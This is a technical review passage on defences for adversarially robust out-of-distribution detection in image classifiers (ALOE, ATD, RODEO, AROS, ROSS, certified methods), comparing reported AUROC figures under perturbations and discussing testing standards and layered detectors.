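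No detector can withstand every change of up to ε per pixel if a normal image and an outlier differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so it could be an altered version of either, and any label the detector gives it will be wrong in one of those cases.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) tested VOS, which trains on outliers sampled in feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, altering all the test images by up to 8/255 reduced its AUROC from 87.9% to 4.2%. Outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, gives no more protection. Chen and colleagues found that changes of just 1/255 reduced its AUROC from 98.5% to 25.1%.

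### ALOE

Chen and colleagues' remedy, ALOE, trains on altered versions of both normal images and real outliers. It minimises

E_in[max_δ −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ E_out[max_δ H(U, p(x′ + δ))],

where δ is a change of at most ε per pixel and λ is 0.5. The first term takes the version of each normal image that the classifier finds hardest to label correctly, and keeps the original label. The second takes the version of each outlier x′ whose class probabilities are furthest from uniform, as measured by the cross-entropy H. Removing the changes turns the formula back into outlier exposure. In practice, a search finds a harmful change for each image, but not necessarily the worst one.

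The table gives averages over six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, with every test image changed by up to 1/255. The last two columns show the share of outliers missed when the detector flags 5% of normal images.

| Training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | Missed, unaltered | Missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax score) | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 100.0% |
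| Altered normal images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| Altered normal images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Training on altered outliers as well as altered normal images improved detection a lot, and ALOE did almost as well as outlier exposure on unaltered images. But ALOE still missed more than half of the altered outliers, which is hard to tell from its AUROC of 91.3%.

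The results were worse for CIFAR-100. ALOE's AUROC on unaltered images was 83.7%, four percentage points lower than outlier exposure's. On altered images, its AUROC was 61.2% and it missed 92.0% of outliers.

### ATD

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that 1/255 is too small a limit, because an image changed by 8/255 still looks the same to a person. They also doubt that a fixed set of real outliers can represent all the outliers a detector might receive. Their adversarially trained discriminator, ATD, adds a generator.

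ATD starts with a feature extractor f that has already learned to classify altered images. A generator G makes artificial features instead of images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that features are normal. The discriminator learns to raise

E_in[min_δ log D(f(x + δ))] + α E_out[min_δ log(1 − D(f(x′ + δ)))] + (1 − α) E_G[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

while the generator learns to lower the last term. The real outliers x′ are food photographs, and α, which sets their weight, is 0.5.

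The formula alters the real images but not the generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reason that the generator already learns to produce examples that the discriminator wrongly accepts, so altering them would be redundant. In a two-dimensional demonstration, altering the generated points did not make the detector robust to altered outliers. They suspect the generated points give the discriminator an unstable target because they keep changing during training. Altering generated examples also lowered the AUROC in their image experiments, though apparently by only one or two percentage points.

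The first of these reasons is weak on its own, because OpenGAN also trains a discriminator against a generator yet did badly on altered images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight outlier datasets, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training set | Detector | Nothing altered | Normal images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenGAN | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
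| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenGAN | 95.8% | 19.8% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 70.1% | 43.8% | 31.7% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 55.3% |

ATD did far better than the other detectors on altered images, even though the testers searched harder for changes that would fool it. On unaltered images, it scored 2.8 percentage points below OpenGAN for CIFAR-10 and 8.1 below for CIFAR-100. These gaps may be overstated, because OpenGAN's usual test procedure lets information leak between the images in a batch.

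Much of ATD's robustness comes from the feature extractor. With an ordinary extractor, the CIFAR-10 AUROC fell from 70.6% on unaltered images to 2.9% with both groups altered. With the robust extractor and a discriminator trained only on unaltered images, it fell from 94.7% to 51.1%.

### RODEO

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) tested how much these defences depend on the choice of training outliers. They took versions of ALOE and ATD trained with Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, and replaced only those photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, both defences did markedly worse, especially on altered images.

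Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the drop to distance from the normal data. But digits, house numbers and noise are also much less varied than the photographs they replaced, so the test can't show whether the drop came from distance or from lower variety.

A theorem about Gaussian distributions supports this view. Suppose normal inputs centre on 0 and test outliers on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift any input by 0.5 towards the detector's threshold. A detector trained on outliers centred on 4 sets its threshold at 2. It wrongly flags 6.7% of altered normal inputs and misses 6.7% of altered outliers. If the training outliers centre on 6, the threshold moves to 3, which cuts false alarms to 0.6% but raises misses to 30.9%.

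A developer could correct this error by moving the threshold back, which wouldn't change the AUROC, so the theorem can't explain a drop in AUROC. The drop more likely occurs because a detector trained on unsuitable outliers learns the wrong features. A second theorem supports this by showing that training with outliers on only one side of the normal data can leave a detector unable to detect outliers on the other side.

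RODEO makes outliers that are both close and varied:

1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". Discard words too similar to the class name.
2. Add noise to a normal image, then let a diffusion model remove it while CLIP steers the result towards one of these words. The amount of noise varies, so some images change more than others.
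3. Discard any result that CLIP still matches too closely to the original class.
4. Train a classifier with an extra class for outliers, using altered versions of both the normal and the generated images.

Unlike ATD, RODEO alters its generated examples. It starts from finished images that stay the same throughout training, so it avoids ATD's problem of examples that change as training proceeds.

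The next table compares sources of training outliers for the RODEO method. Depending on the dataset, the detector must distinguish one normal class from the other classes, or normal scans or products from abnormal ones. Each cell gives the AUROC on unaltered images, then on altered ones. The average covers six datasets.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Head CT scans | Industrial products (MVTec) | Average |
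|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4% / 15.2% | 59.0% / 0.5% | 41.9% / 0.0% | 54.8% / 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% / 69.3% | 61.8% / 1.3% | 64.6% / 0.0% | 76.6% / 36.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2% / 24.7% | 69.9% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 12.7% | 62.4% / 22.7% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 87.3% / 68.6% | 61.5% / 14.9% | 85.1% / 65.6% |

RODEO's images worked only slightly better than ordinary photographs for CIFAR-10, but far better for CT scans, where photographs make poor outliers. RODEO still failed on industrial products. It scored 61.5% on unaltered products, while PatchCore, a detector designed for ordinary conditions, scored 99.6% but fell to 6.5% on altered ones. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that their method lags behind the best detectors on unaltered images.

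### Near outliers and newer defences

Averages over many outlier datasets made ATD and RODEO look more robust than they are on near outliers. Mirzaei and Mathis, who developed their own method, AROS, retested both with one CIFAR dataset as the normal data and the other as the outliers, altering all images by up to 8/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 normal, unaltered | CIFAR-10 normal, altered | CIFAR-100 normal, unaltered | CIFAR-100 normal, altered |
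|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 87.9% | 4.2% | 71.3% | 5.4% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 43.6% | 1.3% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 57.5% | 12.1% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 61.5% | 29.0% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 74.3% | 67.0% |

On near outliers, every earlier defence did worse than guessing once the images were altered. AROS samples outliers in feature space, much as VOS does, but then passes the features through a system that settles at a stable point over time. For example, if a feature z follows dz/dt = −z, a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.005 after three units of time. Training places the stable points for normal inputs and outliers far apart, so the effect of a small change to the input should fade before it reaches the score.

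Most of AROS's robustness comes from its stability loss. When Mirzaei and Mathis kept the robust features and generated outliers but trained with an ordinary loss, the AUROC on altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. Removing only the method's way of sampling outliers lowered it to 76.5%. On larger images, with ImageNet as the training set and textures as outliers, AROS scored lower than VOS on unaltered images (78.3% versus 86.7%) but much higher on altered ones (69.2% versus 0.8%).

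Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report even better figures for SaGD, which trains on altered normal images and needs no outliers. For CIFAR-100, its average AUROC over six outlier datasets was 87.3% on unaltered images and 88.1% on images altered by a standard method. However, the worst possible change can't improve detection, because leaving the image alone is always an option, so the test must have missed more harmful changes. The test was also milder than the one ATD's designers used, in which ATD scored 55.3% on altered images rather than 66.2%.

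ROSS, introduced by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works with a classifier that has already finished training. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and computes an existing confidence score for each, with higher values for more normal inputs. It then combines the median m with the typical deviation from it, σ:

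min(c, m) + max(0, m − c)(1 + λ/σ).

The cutoff c is a value that 95% of normal validation images exceed, and λ is 0.05. An input whose score exceeds the cutoff by 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 if σ is 0.05, but only 0.02 if σ is 0.5. The bonus therefore favours inputs whose scores are both high and stable.

ROSS raised the AUROC of the GEN score on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 3.5% to 54.3% when outliers were changed by up to 8/255, and from 26.0% to 56.9% when normal images were changed instead. Both results are only slightly better than guessing, and the changes targeted GEN rather than the complete ROSS score. On unaltered images, ROSS averaged 85.3% on near outliers and 84.4% on far ones, below the 88.0% and 90.7% that Denipitiyage and colleagues reported for the plain softmax score. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a first defence that needs little computation, and acknowledge that adversarial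 training may work better against stronger changes.

All these results depend on how well the testers searched for harmful changes. As *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) points out, failing to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size is harmful. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtains one by tracking the range of values each unit in a network could take. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through the network gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every allowed version of an outlier. The method barely reduces classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the certificate doesn't rule out false alarms on altered normal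 images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certificates to standard detectors and adds a diffusion model that removes noise from the input.

### Sixteen detectors and four levels of testing

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors added after training would flag normal images that had been altered to mislead the classifier, not the detector.

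None of the 16 detectors was reliable. When images were altered in one standard way to mislead an ImageNet classifier, the softmax score had an AUROC of 4.1%, because the changes made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers. The Mahalanobis score reached 99.95% in the same test, but fell to 49.2% with a different method that searches for the smallest change that would mislead the classifier.

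People disagree about whether a detector should flag these images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so flagging it is a false alarm. By that standard, some of the low scores are not failures. But a developer who wants to catch any input the classifier is likely to get wrong would want the detector to flag the altered sign.

Changes aimed at the classifier are a weak test of the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, an earlier defence, its AUROC was 81.3% against changes that targeted the classifier and 54.4% against changes that targeted the detector.

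Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong, standard methods of altering images, without settings that weaken them.
2. Use large datasets such as ImageNet and several kinds of network.
3. Develop a countermeasure and examine how somebody might get around it.
4. Test against changes designed for that particular defence, including outliers altered to look normal.

They want every new detector to undergo at least the first level, but don't consider the fourth an essential goal for OOD detection. The fourth level is still the relevant one for a detector that somebody has a reason to mislead. ALOE, ATD and RODEO partly meet it because their designers chose changes that target the detectors' own scores.

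### Two layers facing the same altered input

Under the any-layer rule, an altered outlier goes undetected only if the same change brings its score below the threshold in every layer. An altered normal input causes a false alarm if the change pushes its score above the threshold in even one layer. With fixed thresholds, adding a layer can make outliers harder to disguise but false alarms easier to cause. Adding a layer under the all-layers rule has the opposite effects.

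A second layer helps less if the same changes mislead both layers. The correlation between their errors on ordinary inputs isn't enough to predict this, because someone who knows both layers can search for a change that misleads both. None of the robust-detection studies discussed here compares one layer with two when both layers receive the same altered input, and Amigo and colleagues tested their watchdog on ordinary images of digits and clothing.

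The closest evidence on whether layering detectors helps against deliberate changes is indirect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD on images altered to mislead seven other detectors. Its AUROC was between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% when the changes targeted ATD itself. Changes aimed at one detector lost much of their effect on another, which suggests that a second layer could help against an attacker who knows only the first. Li and Li's cascade also classified altered photographs more accurately than its best single layer, but those changes targeted the classifier the cascade was protecting.

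A proof that one layer flags every allowed version of an outlier, called a certificate, would give firmer support. Because the system flags an input whenever any layer does, the proof would hold for the whole system too. Without a certificate, a fair test would choose changes that target the complete system and compare it with the first layer alone, with both set to the same false positive rate on altered normal inputs.
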